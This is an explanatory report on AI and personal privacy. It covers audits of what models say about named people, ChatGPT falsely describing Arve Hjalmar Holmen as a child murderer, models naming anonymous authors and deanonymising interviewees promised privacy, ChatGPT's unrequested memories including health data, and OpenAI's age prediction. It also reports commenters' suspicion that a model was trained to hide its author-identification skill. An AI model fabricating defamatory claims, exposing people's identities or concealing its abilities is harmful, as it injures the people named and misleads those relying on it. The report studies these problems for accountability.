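| Sex or gender | 99% | 94% | 101 of 107 |
| Number of people killed | 30% | 88% | 7 of 8 |
| Sexual orientation | 88% | 84% | 51 of 61 |
| Native language | 92% | 77% | 43 of 56 |
| Eye color | 92% | 72% | 39 of 54 |
| Hair color | 79% | 72% | 31 of 43 |
| Facial hair | 32% | 71% | 10 of 14 |
| Awards received | 16% | 67% | 2 of 3 |
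| Languages spoken | 86% | 63% | 19 of 30 |
| Citizenship | 89% | 62% | 18 of 29 |
| Place of education | 56% | 60% | 6 of 10 |
| *Place of birth* | 70% | 38% | 15 of 39 |
| *Mother's name* | 62% | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| *Occupation* | 61% | 7% | 2 of 30 |
| *Date of birth* | 83% | 4% | 2 of 45 |
| *Height* | 34% | 0% | 0 of 47 |

Another 155 EU residents had answered a survey without using the tool, bringing the total to 458. Only 4.5% of them thought a language model couldn't answer personal questions about them. They worried most about their phone number, home and medical conditions. But when the later participants could choose what to test, fewer than 3% chose phone number or medical condition, so the audit provides little evidence about the facts people most want to protect.

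Participants regarded only 4% of the answers as privacy violations, and most felt neutral about them. Even so, 72% wanted to be able to erase or correct what models generate about them.

### Memory or a good guess?

GPT-4o did better on ordinary people than on famous ones for four of the 11 features: number of people killed, facial hair, awards and place of education. Memory can't explain this, since the training text must have contained far more about the famous people. The samples are tiny, with only three participants for awards. For the number of people killed, models tend to answer "0" for anyone, which is nearly always right.

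Names explain much of the rest, because a first name usually reveals a person's sex, and a full name often suggests a country and so a language. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who didn't. It was slightly lower for people with rare names (45.6%) than for those with common ones (50.0%). If GPT-4o had been recalling facts about individuals, it should have been more accurate for people with rare names, because fewer people share them.

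The best evidence that models recall facts about people rather than guess them is that accuracy was 60.8% on features that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% on the others. But gender and native language are often online and also easy to guess, which may explain part of the gap. Occupation is a fairer test because it is often online but hard to guess from a name. Of the 30 participants who tested it, 25 said their occupation was online, and GPT-4o got two right.

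Staufer and Morehouse also argue that GPT-4o wasn't just giving the most common answer, because it did well even for participants with blue eyes, a less common trait. They acknowledge that it may have used the name, but they don't consider the letters in the request. Each random pair of letters contains at least one vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can come only from the participant's true answer. A model that completes "eye color is bl" with "blue" will tend to be right about blue-eyed people whatever their names are.

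The same hint would help with any feature that has few possible values, which are the features GPT-4o scored well on. Two letters reveal much less about an occupation or a mother's name. The hint isn't always enough, since GPT-4o was right about handedness for only one participant in 17, probably because it tends to answer "ambidextrous". But in a check with Llama 3.1 8B on famous people, leaving out the random letters hardly changed the result (53.0% against 53.5%), so they seem to do little to offset the true ones.

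### A control that would settle it

Recall is easiest to tell from guessing on facts that have many possible values and that a name doesn't predict. A full date of birth is the clearest case, since a random guess has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. Names of parents and siblings, phone numbers and employers are also useful. GPT-4o showed little sign of recalling these facts about the participants. It got one of seven employers right, but none of eight fathers' names, ten siblings' names or four phone numbers.

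These low scores don't prove that GPT-4o lacked such facts, because the instruction to correct the last word often cut long answers short, especially dates. The 83% for famous people's birthdays may be too high, because the automatic scoring could accept a wrong date that was similar to the true one. The same results list zero recall for dates of birth in all eight models, although a correct date should count towards both measures.

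A better control would repeat each request and change only the name. For example, it would repeat Marta Lopes's request about her eye color, including the hint "bl", under the name of another Portuguese woman of about the same age. The hint, the usual default answers and most of what the name suggests would stay the same, so they couldn't explain a difference in accuracy. If GPT-4o is right about 72% of participants' eye colors with their own names and 70% with the swapped names, at most 2 percentage points come from anything it associates with the particular person.

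The invented names in the audit can't serve as the control because Staufer and Morehouse combined first names and surnames from different countries. The two halves often suggest different backgrounds, whereas a real name usually gives consistent clues. The scrambled names in the 2025 study are closer to the right control, but LMP2 doesn't include them.

That omission may matter, because when Staufer and Morehouse ran both methods on the same famous people with the same Llama model, the original method counted 6% of the wordings about sex or gender as memorized, and LMP2 counted 54%. Staufer had attributed the low figure to safety training. A simpler explanation may be that "Jane Eod" still sounds like a woman's name, so comparing the real name with scrambled ones removes most of what the name reveals. The letters "fe" or "ma" in LMP2's requests could also explain some of the increase.

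Staufer and colleagues conclude that an output alone can't show whether a model memorized a record, inferred the fact from cues, combined indirect clues or relied on what is common in the population. This is true of a single answer, but comparing many answers under real and swapped names could still measure how much the answers depend on the individual, even if it can't identify the page the model learned from. If a model's training corpus is public, researchers could also search it for the name.

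Their follow-up describes other difficulties that a swap wouldn't solve. People change jobs and homes, so an answer that is wrong now may once have been true. The audit works only in English and the Latin alphabet. A chatbot may also identify someone from other clues, such as writing style. Or it may search the web, so its answer can change even if the model doesn't.

### The invented crimes of Arve Hjalmar Holmen

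Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that ChatGPT falsely said his two sons, aged 7 and 10, "were tragically found dead in a pond" in December 2020. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT also falsely said that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison for murdering the two boys and that he had tried to kill a third son.

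Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that ChatGPT got Holmen's home town and the number and gender of his children right, and he said the boys' age gap was roughly correct too. The model could have learned these details from text about him, or made lucky guesses based on his Norwegian name. Asking the same question about similar Norwegian names, and counting how often the answer is Trondheim, would help to distinguish the two. Either way, the true details made the false ones more believable to anyone who knew a little about him.

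The model writes both kinds of detail in the same way, so the user can't tell them apart. If the training text contains no events or dates for this person's biography, the model can fill the gap with events typical of other biographies. It can also give a person the wrong role in events they are really connected to. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes an earlier case in which ChatGPT confused a court reporter with the cases he had covered and presented him as a criminal.

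As with GPT-4o mini's personality scores, getting the same answer twice is little evidence that it is true. In the LMP2 audit of famous people, GPT-4o's average confidence score was 0.81 for dates of birth and 0.85 for net worth. By the audit's scoring, 83% of its answers about dates of birth were right, but only 1% of its answers about net worth were.

On 20 March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of violating Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models.

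ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, and noyb attributes the change to web search. Web search doesn't remove whatever associations the model's parameters hold. According to heise online, OpenAI said in an earlier complaint case over a wrong date of birth that it couldn't correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

The Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority by June 2025. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

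Staufer and Morehouse propose treating a model's consistent outputs about a person as personal data, whether or not they are true, and giving the person a limited right to have them corrected or erased. The right would not cover inconsistent outputs. If ChatGPT falsely said Holmen had committed crimes in one reply and gave a different answer the next time, he would not have this right, even though a single reply can damage someone's reputation.

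## Naming the author of an unsigned text

The name audits gave a model a name and asked for facts, but a model can also work in the opposite direction, from a person's words to their name. Naming someone reveals more than guessing their age or politics, because a name leads to everything else on record about them. The model may recognise the writer from text it saw in training, using only its parameters, or it may search for someone who fits clues in the text.

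### Kelsey Piper's drafts

The journalist Kelsey Piper tests new models by giving them passages from her unpublished drafts and asking who wrote them. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), she reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named her in April 2026 after reading the first 125 words of a column about the Ukrainian television series *Servant of the People*. ChatGPT guessed the political writer Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

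Piper had memory switched off and used incognito mode, which should have kept her name out of Claude's context window. She got the same answer through the API, which lets developers send text to a model without using the chat app, and a friend got it on his own computer. Such checks matter because saved information can influence Claude's guesses. Claude first gave one of Piper's readers several other names, most of them writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the preferences, Claude kept answering "Kelsey Piper".

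The opening of a political column considerably narrows down who might have written it, so Piper also tried other kinds of writing. Claude named her as the author of a report on a pupil's schoolwork, a film review and, after about 500 words, a fantasy novel. It also recognised a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also identified her as the author of the film review and the essay. The essay was about competitive debating, which she concedes may have helped.

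Claude failed on passages by friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names. For one friend's messages in a group chat, it named two other members of the group, one of them Piper. She thinks friends pick up one another's style. Another reader of Piper's article suggested that Claude had learned from its training text that Piper likes to set this puzzle, and so guesses her whenever the style roughly fits. Her checks can't rule this out, because such a tendency would be stored in the model's parameters and appear on every computer. A better check would be to give Claude many passages by other people and count how often it wrongly answers "Kelsey Piper".

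### What volunteers' reports can't show

Other writers soon tried the test on themselves. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of her unpublished science fiction novel and from fewer words of her eulogy for her mother. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude also identified its writer Tom Chivers from part of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence that Claude can recognise a style, because the book may have been in its training data.

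These reports show that Claude can name some writers, but they don't give an error rate. Suppose 1,000 writers try the test and Claude names 50 of them. If all 50 post about it and only 10 of the others do, readers will see five successes for every failure, although the true success rate is 5%. People who try the test also tend to have published a lot. And a writer who keeps adding text until Claude answers correctly has given it several attempts.

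Enthusiasts call a model's ability to identify who wrote an unsigned text "truesight". The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory*, a list of links, includes several posts with titles about Claude Opus 4.7 being able to identify a particular named writer, and none with a title about a failure.

*Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests by a writer with a very small online presence. Opus 4.7 had often named this writer, but the next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and was wrong every time it guessed. A better-known writer replied that Opus 4.8 had failed to recognise one of their articles but had recognised 500 words of another. Some commenters suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide the skill, while others thought the skill itself had got worse. A few attempts by a few people are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is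 right.

### A test on 18,677 texts

Earlier researchers had mostly given models texts to compare. In the AIDBench test by Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024), for example, models judged whether two texts had the same author, which they can do without having heard of the author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, instead repeated Piper's test on a large scale. Each model saw a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates, and had to name the author.

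| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reviews for ICML 2020 | 15,136 | 56% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
| Reviews from six researchers' own files | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Research papers (any co-author counts) | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
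| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| Signed reviews from open journals | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |

The score for signed reviews is low partly because AI wrote half of them, according to a detector. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 39% of the other reviews.

ICML, a large machine learning conference, never published these reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models can't have memorized the answers. The researcher who ran this part of the study had co-chaired the conference's programme and didn't share the reviews with his co-authors. The papers, stories, comments and journal reviews all appeared online after the release of Opus 5.5.

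ICML had 3,342 different reviewers, so a model that always guessed the same name would score close to zero. A habit of guessing Kelsey Piper may have helped in Piper's own test, but such a habit can't explain these results.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused to name an author for fewer than 2% of the texts, so the change in Opus 4.8 did not last. In a different set-up, though, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for about a quarter of the same Reddit comments. A model may be able to identify an author even when it refuses to name one.

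The best predictor of success was the model's familiarity with the author. Desai and colleagues gave each model names without any text and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, compared with 2% for people who had not posted there at all. These findings are consistent with the results for Piper's friends and with those on the facts that models associate with a name, which were far better for famous people than for private ones.

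These percentages don't apply to people in general. ICML reviewers are mostly researchers with published papers. The Reddit comments were all at least 200 words long and came from forums chosen because people write at length there. The most active users also contributed more of the comments, so Fable 5.2 named the author of 31% of comments but only 26% of users even once. It did better on longer stories, recognising the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories.

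### Topic and style

A model that names an author may be using the prose style, or it may be using the subject matter and associating it with people who tend to write about it. The LessWrong post *Truesight* lists other mundane explanations that a fair test should exclude, such as facts stated in the text, names of companies and places, distinctive formatting and memorized passages.

Desai and colleagues measured how much topic contributes by giving Opus 5.5 different amounts of information from 34 recent papers on language technology. The model named one of a paper's authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. For papers, then, knowing the field accounts for most of the model's success. The comparison isn't exact, because with keywords or an abstract the model had to name two people who work on the problem, while with the full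 text it had to say who wrote the paper.

Topic is much less useful for identifying reviewers, since many people are qualified to review any given paper. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time when given the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% when it read the review.

Style isn't the only clue to who wrote a full text, which also contains opinions, favourite examples and references. Of the signed journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work, and Fable 5.2 named 80% of those reviewers but only 17% of the others.

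To reduce the influence of style, the researchers had Gemini rewrite texts in a less recognisable style while keeping the content the same. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from about 41% to about 15% on the researchers' private reviews, from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and only from 35% to 31% on papers. Style seems to matter a great deal for reviews and very little for papers, but these differences are only a rough measure because a rewrite can leave traces of the old style or lose some content. The results also show that having an AI rewrite a text gives its author limited protection.

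Another way to control for topic is to have the model choose between people in the same field. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested models on closely related experts, such as a reviewer might consider when guessing who wrote a paper. The models identified the author from a small amount of scientific text better than human reviewers did.

Models' explanations don't establish how they identify an author. When Claude correctly named Piper as the author of a film review, it explained that effective altruists, whose movement she has links to, famously love the film. Piper doubts that they do, and thinks such explanations are made up afterwards. The explanations that Desai and colleagues checked were more accurate, with outside sources supporting 96% of the checkable claims. But a claim about a text can be true without being the reason the model chose a name.

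### Searching for a match

Someone a model doesn't recognise may still have a profile somewhere that matches what they write. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) identified people mainly from what they had revealed about themselves, such as their jobs, interests and home towns, with writing style as an additional clue.

Their first test used 338 people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum, and who had linked their account to their LinkedIn page. The researchers summarized each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a model that could search the web. It found the right person 226 times, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name 86 times. (The published counts add up to 337.)

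Two figures describe such a result. Precision is the share of the names given that are right, and recall is the share of the people who could have been found that the model did find:

precision = 226 / (226 + 25) = 90%

recall = 226 / 338 = 67%

The model abstains when it gives no name. Abstaining lowers recall, because that person is not identified, but it does not lower precision. If the model had been forced to guess in the other 86 cases and had got 10 of them right, recall would have risen only slightly, to 70%, but precision would have dropped from 90% to 70%.

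The same trade-off applies to recognition from parameters. On the public texts in Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall. It reported a confidence of 25% or more for only a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Treating the other answers as abstentions would raise precision from 27% to 87% and lower recall from 27% to about 22% (0.25 × 0.87).

Lermen and colleagues ran their second test on people who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of interviews in which 125 scientists described how they use AI. The model tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names to be right, for a precision of 82% and a recall of 27%. They had no list of true names, so they compared each transcript with the person's academic record, and they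 say the real success rate is uncertain.

### Are truly anonymous people harder to find?

The Hacker News result has the opposite weakness, in that the 67% is probably too high for people who are trying to hide. The researchers could check the answers only because these people had linked their accounts to their real names, and people who do that have little reason to be careful about what they post. Lermen and colleagues say that such profiles are much easier to identify than most anonymous ones.

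They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better to other people, since nothing would make a cautious model guess wrong more often about them. Even if that is right, the 90% precision would not carry over. The model named the wrong person for 25 of 338 users, or about 7%. If it made the same share of wrong guesses about more careful users but correctly identified only 20% of them, its precision would be 20 / (20 + 7), or 74%.

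The model may also have identified some of the 226 from its training data rather than from the web. The researchers suspect that Hacker News is part of most training data, and the study doesn't separate the two sources.

### What reasoning adds

To see which part of the process does the work, Lermen and colleagues built a separate matching test with no open web search. It started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. The process had four stages:

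1. **Extract.** A language model turns each person's posts into a short summary of what they reveal.
2. **Search.** Software compares the summaries and shortlists the most similar candidates.
3. **Reason.** A language model reads the shortlist, picks the likeliest candidate or none, and checks the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, and the system abstains below a chosen cut-off.

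Raising the cut-off increases precision and lowers recall, so the researchers compared methods by recall at a fixed precision. At 99% precision, search alone found 4.4% of the people, or about 43. Adding the reasoning stage raised this to 45.1%, or about 445 people, with four or five wrong names. An older method, adapted from research that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%, or one person.

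At 90% precision, reasoning only doubled recall, from 26% to 54%. Reasoning helps more at the stricter precision level because a similarity score can rank two programmers from the same city almost equally, while a model that reads both summaries may detect that one programmer changed jobs in the wrong year.

People are much easier to identify when they reveal more. In another test, the researchers tried to match Reddit users' activity in a large film forum with their activity in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, they could match 3% of the users who had discussed just one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

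### Large pools and rare matches

A larger pool of candidates contains more people who resemble the target by chance. Suppose one stranger in 10,000 matches at least as well as the right person. A pool of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing such a lookalike, while a pool of 89,000 will contain about nine. If the system keeps naming the best match it finds, it will be wrong more often. To keep precision at 90%, it has to abstain more often, which lowers recall.

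Measured recall fell more slowly than this example suggests, presumably because many people have a combination of details that nobody else in the pool shares. When the pool of Hacker News users grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55% with the reasoning stage and from 48% to 27% without it. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that recall would be about 45% for a pool of a million.

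Narrowing the pool of candidates raises accuracy, including for models that rely on knowledge stored in their parameters. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers to choose from, its accuracy on a sample of reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

In the LinkedIn test, everyone had a matching account somewhere in the pool. Outside a test, many people have none, and any name the system gives for them is wrong. Write π for the share of people who do have a match. Among those people, let T be the share the system identifies correctly and W the share for whom it names the wrong person. Let F be the share of people without a match for whom it names someone anyway. Then

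precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

If everyone has a match, a system with T = 60%, W = 5% and F = 5% has a precision of 60 / 65, or 92%. If the rates stay the same but only 100 of 10,000 people have a match, the system finds 60 of them and names the wrong person for 5. It also gives a name for 495 of the other 9,900, so only 60 of its 560 names are right, a precision of 11%.

A stricter cut-off can make up for some of this. Lermen and colleagues report that, in a test on Reddit accounts, their method could still find 9% of the people who had a match at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had one. That figure is uncertain because it requires the system to wrongly name at most about one in a million of the people without a match, and the researchers had only about 5,000 such people to test. They must have seen no wrong names at that cut-off, but the true rate could still be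 as high as one in 1,700. At that rate, a search covering a million people would produce 9 correct names and about 600 wrong ones.

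## ChatGPT's stored memories and age estimates

ChatGPT conversations on the same account are already linked, so ChatGPT doesn't have to compare writing styles to connect them. One OpenAI system uses the account's history to keep notes about the user and add them to later chats, and another uses it to estimate whether the user is under 18.

### From a chat to a stored note

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 with saved memories, short notes that the model writes during a conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced how this works in real chat logs. When a message contains something that may be useful later, the model sends a sentence about it to a tool called "bio", which stores the sentence with the account. One such sentence was "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation."

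According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, saved memories had two weaknesses. The model relied on strong cues to write them, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and they went out of date. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called dreaming, that works out what to remember from past chats. The version introduced in 2026 also revises old memories. For example, after a user's July trip to Singapore, it changes a note that they are going there to say that they went.

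According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail in later chats, depending on plan and region. It looks for relevant material in these sources and adds it to the context window when that is likely to improve a reply. It can also use stored details in web searches, for instance by adding the user's location to a search for restaurants.

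The memory summary in ChatGPT's settings leaves out some details, and the list of sources that may appear under a reply doesn't show everything that influenced it. To remove a fact, a user has to delete both the chat it came from and any saved memory made from that chat, because ChatGPT may still draw on whichever is left. The option "Don't mention this again" makes a subject come up less often but doesn't delete the original information.

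### A remark about Nirvana

In the simplest case, the user states a preference and ChatGPT uses it. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch.

Dash and colleagues found a case in which a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." This is a reasonable guess, but the user may have been making a playlist for a friend.

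Suppose the same person asks, weeks later, what to listen to on a long drive. The software puts "User likes Nirvana" into the context window, perhaps next to a note about a job the user mentioned. If the original request isn't there, nothing shows that the Nirvana note is a guess while the job note records something the user said. The model recommends grunge, and if the user asks why, it can cite the saved memory.

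Someone reading the first chat might have put the chance that the user likes Nirvana at 85%, but the note doesn't include that estimate. If a later process infers from the note that the user likes 1990s rock in general, and that inference is 80% reliable, the chance that both notes are true is only 68%, even though both are stated as facts.

### What 2,050 entries contain

To find out what ChatGPT saves, Dash and colleagues studied the chat histories of 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The users had requested copies of their data under EU data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of the users had saved memories, 2,050 in total. In the conversations that produced these memories, about one message in eleven triggered one. All the memories came from the "bio" tool, so the findings apply better to the older saved memories than to the newer background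 summaries.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found them in 84 cases. They may have missed some requests, because the search terms they list are English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in other languages, but they would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion. OpenAI's rules allow unrequested memories if the information might be useful later.

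GPT-4o then labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data under EU law, and 7% as containing data that the law specially protects, such as health information. ChatGPT had saved something about health for 35% of participants, although OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

The 28% figure is rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries themselves, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time. The legal definition also covers any information about an identifiable person, so a lawyer could argue that nearly every note attached to a named account qualifies.

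Dash and colleagues also report psychological information in 52% of entries. Some of it is intimate, such as a note that a user fears failure when making major career decisions. But their categories come from research on how people understand other minds, and the "desires" category includes ordinary preferences and goals. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological entries and emotions in 14%. Much of the 52% may therefore be the kind of information the feature was designed to remember.

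### Where the 84% comes from

The study's summary says that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said. The figure comes from counting matching words. For each memory, the researchers calculated

overlap = words in the memory that also appear in the context / all words in the memory

and then averaged the results. By this definition, the other 16% are words without a match. They are not a group of some 330 invented memories.

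The result depends heavily on the text used for comparison. Average overlap was 47% with the message that triggered the memory and 63% with all the user's messages in the conversation up to that point. It rose to 70% when the researchers added memories that ChatGPT had already written in the same conversation, and to 84% when they added memories from the user's other conversations. The increase from 63% to 84% therefore comes from comparing ChatGPT's memories with its own earlier memories.

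Word overlap can mislead. The memory "User likes Nirvana" has a 33% overlap with the message "Give me bands like Nirvana" because only one of its three words appears there. If an earlier memory says "User likes hiking", then "User" and "likes" also match and the overlap rises to 100%, although the evidence about Nirvana hasn't changed. The memory could score 100% even if the user had written that they don't like the band.

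For a second, more informative measure, GPT-4o read each memory with the user's history and rated how well the history supported the memory. This table gives examples of the ratings.

| Rating | Share of memories | What the user wrote | What ChatGPT saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% | A request for questions to ask at a job interview | The user is preparing for the interview |
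| Logically inferred | 14% | A question about a remark by Schopenhauer | The user is exploring Schopenhauer's concept of the subject |
| Weakly supported | 5% | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | The user likes Nirvana |
| Unsupported | 4% | A request for a cover letter, with a file attached | The user's name |

These ratings depended much less on ChatGPT's earlier memories. On the five-point scale, they averaged 4.11 with the conversation alone and 4.25 with all the earlier memories. Two of the researchers also rated 50 of the memories and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the memories went beyond what the user had said, usually only slightly.

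A memory rated as unsupported can still be true. The name in the last row was probably correct, because ChatGPT could read it in the attached file, which GPT-4o didn't see when it rated the memory. Even a memory that repeats the user's words exactly is false if the user was joking, playing a character or pasting in someone else's text. It can also become false when the user changes jobs. Only the users could say which entries were true, and none of the study's measures of grounding involved asking them.

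People who want to keep a fact out of memory can try asking in general terms. Dash and colleagues trained models to suggest such rewrites, for example changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with about 36 messages, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites to be more private than the originals. The test didn't check whether ChatGPT would still save a memory after the rewritten message, and a question about quitting cannabis still gives some evidence about the person asking.

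### What memory does to the answers

Stored notes help most when the right answer depends on facts about the user. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy to use automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT writes a long guide to checking whether cameras, housings and flashes are compatible. With memory, it names the part that fits the equipment the user has on record.

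In another demonstration, an outdated note spoils an answer. A user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open tonight. Because the note places the user in Singapore, ChatGPT lists restaurants there that are open at five in the morning. The restaurants may well exist and be open, so someone checking each fact separately might find no error. With an updated memory, ChatGPT looks for places near the user's home.

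OpenAI reports that its 2026 system recalls relevant facts better than earlier versions. In its recall test, the model gets a question that requires a fact about the user and is rewarded for using that fact correctly. This test can't detect worse answers to questions that have nothing to do with the user.

Other experiments suggest this kind of harm is possible. Earlier chats changed two open models' medical answers in Kearney and colleagues' study, and a stored note about a sport changed GPT-5's career advice in another experiment. Neither experiment used ChatGPT's memory system, but that system also works by adding text about the user to the context window.

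A direct test would ask the model the same factual questions with and without a user's memories and score both sets of answers against a key. It should count wrong answers that become right separately from right answers that become wrong. If memory corrected 40 answers out of 1,000 and spoiled 60, accuracy would fall by only two percentage points, even though a tenth of the answers had changed for reasons unrelated to the question.

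### What users accept

How people feel about such inferences is separate from whether the inferences are right. Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users to react to 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their own chat histories. Unlike the stored memory "User likes Nirvana," each inference has a confidence score and a link to the messages behind it.

In one version of the sick-leave example, the user says she can still send some client work that night, and the tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure at work while ill.

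On average, participants were more curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or misrepresented the person. Others were accurate, but the participant wanted them hidden or saw no reason for the system to have them.

These two complaints need different controls. Users can correct or delete a wrong inference in ChatGPT's memory settings. Some participants were happy for an accurate but private inference to exist but wanted to limit who else could use it. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider making and using inferences, even if they were very concerned about privacy. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps doing so. Monteiro and colleagues note that OpenAI has already introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations.

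Eighteen people are too few to estimate how common these attitudes are, and people who agree to upload their chat history to a research tool are probably less worried about privacy than most. But the tool prioritized the inferences it rated most sensitive, which should have made participants more uncomfortable. They also reacted to this tool's inferences, which may differ from what ChatGPT stores.

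Monteiro and colleagues distinguish stated facts from inferences. This distinction is useful for deciding what to show people, but ChatGPT's saved memories mix the two in one list.

### Estimating age from account behaviour

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The system runs separately from memory and from the model's replies. Unlike the experiments that inferred age from text or activations, it also uses how people use their accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age.

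The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about to the list of signals. IT之家's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, dates an update of OpenAI's support pages to 7 October. It presents the detection as new, although the detection had begun nine months earlier. OpenAI says on the help page that the prediction "is not perfect" but doesn't give an error rate or the weight of each signal.

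The age-estimation system can override the date of birth a user entered. Since August 2026, OpenAI has put users in ChatGPT for Teens if the system classes them as under 18 or if they say they are between 13 and 17. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI official who says that teenagers don't need to create a new account or change anything. The teen version shows no advertisements and reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play and the promotion of unhealthy dieting.

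An adult mistakenly classified as a minor gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. An adult who chooses the selfie may therefore be relying on a second estimate, based on their face, to correct the first. After a successful check, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

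### When the chatbot knows and the account doesn't change

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the system for *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 messages, during and after school hours, about middle-school homework, locker combinations, the start of puberty and similar subjects. They also said they were 13.

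ChatGPT's replies took the user's age into account. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes one that began "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing." Yet none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The model that wrote the replies had the user's age in its context window, but the system that controls the account setting did not act on it.

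A single sentence may not justify moving an account, because parents ask questions on behalf of their children, teachers paste in pupils' work, and novelists write in the voice of a 13-year-old. But if 5% of accounts registered to adults belonged to minors, and minors were 50 times as likely as adults to say repeatedly that they are 13, such statements would raise the chance that the user is a minor from 5% to 72%.

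OpenAI also said in January that it defaults to "a safer experience" when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. New accounts with a week of history seem to fit that description. Perhaps the system relied heavily on the stated age of 19, or it needs more than a week of activity before it changes an account.

The test can't provide an error rate because it used only a few accounts and the testers were pretending to be teenagers. Sending 1,000 messages in a week is also unusual, so a system that looks at patterns of use might reasonably fail to recognise it as a teenager's behaviour.

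### Missed teenagers and misplaced adults

According to Sherwood News and The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ChatGPT's age-estimation system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate would affect about 12 million people. The 12% figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since.

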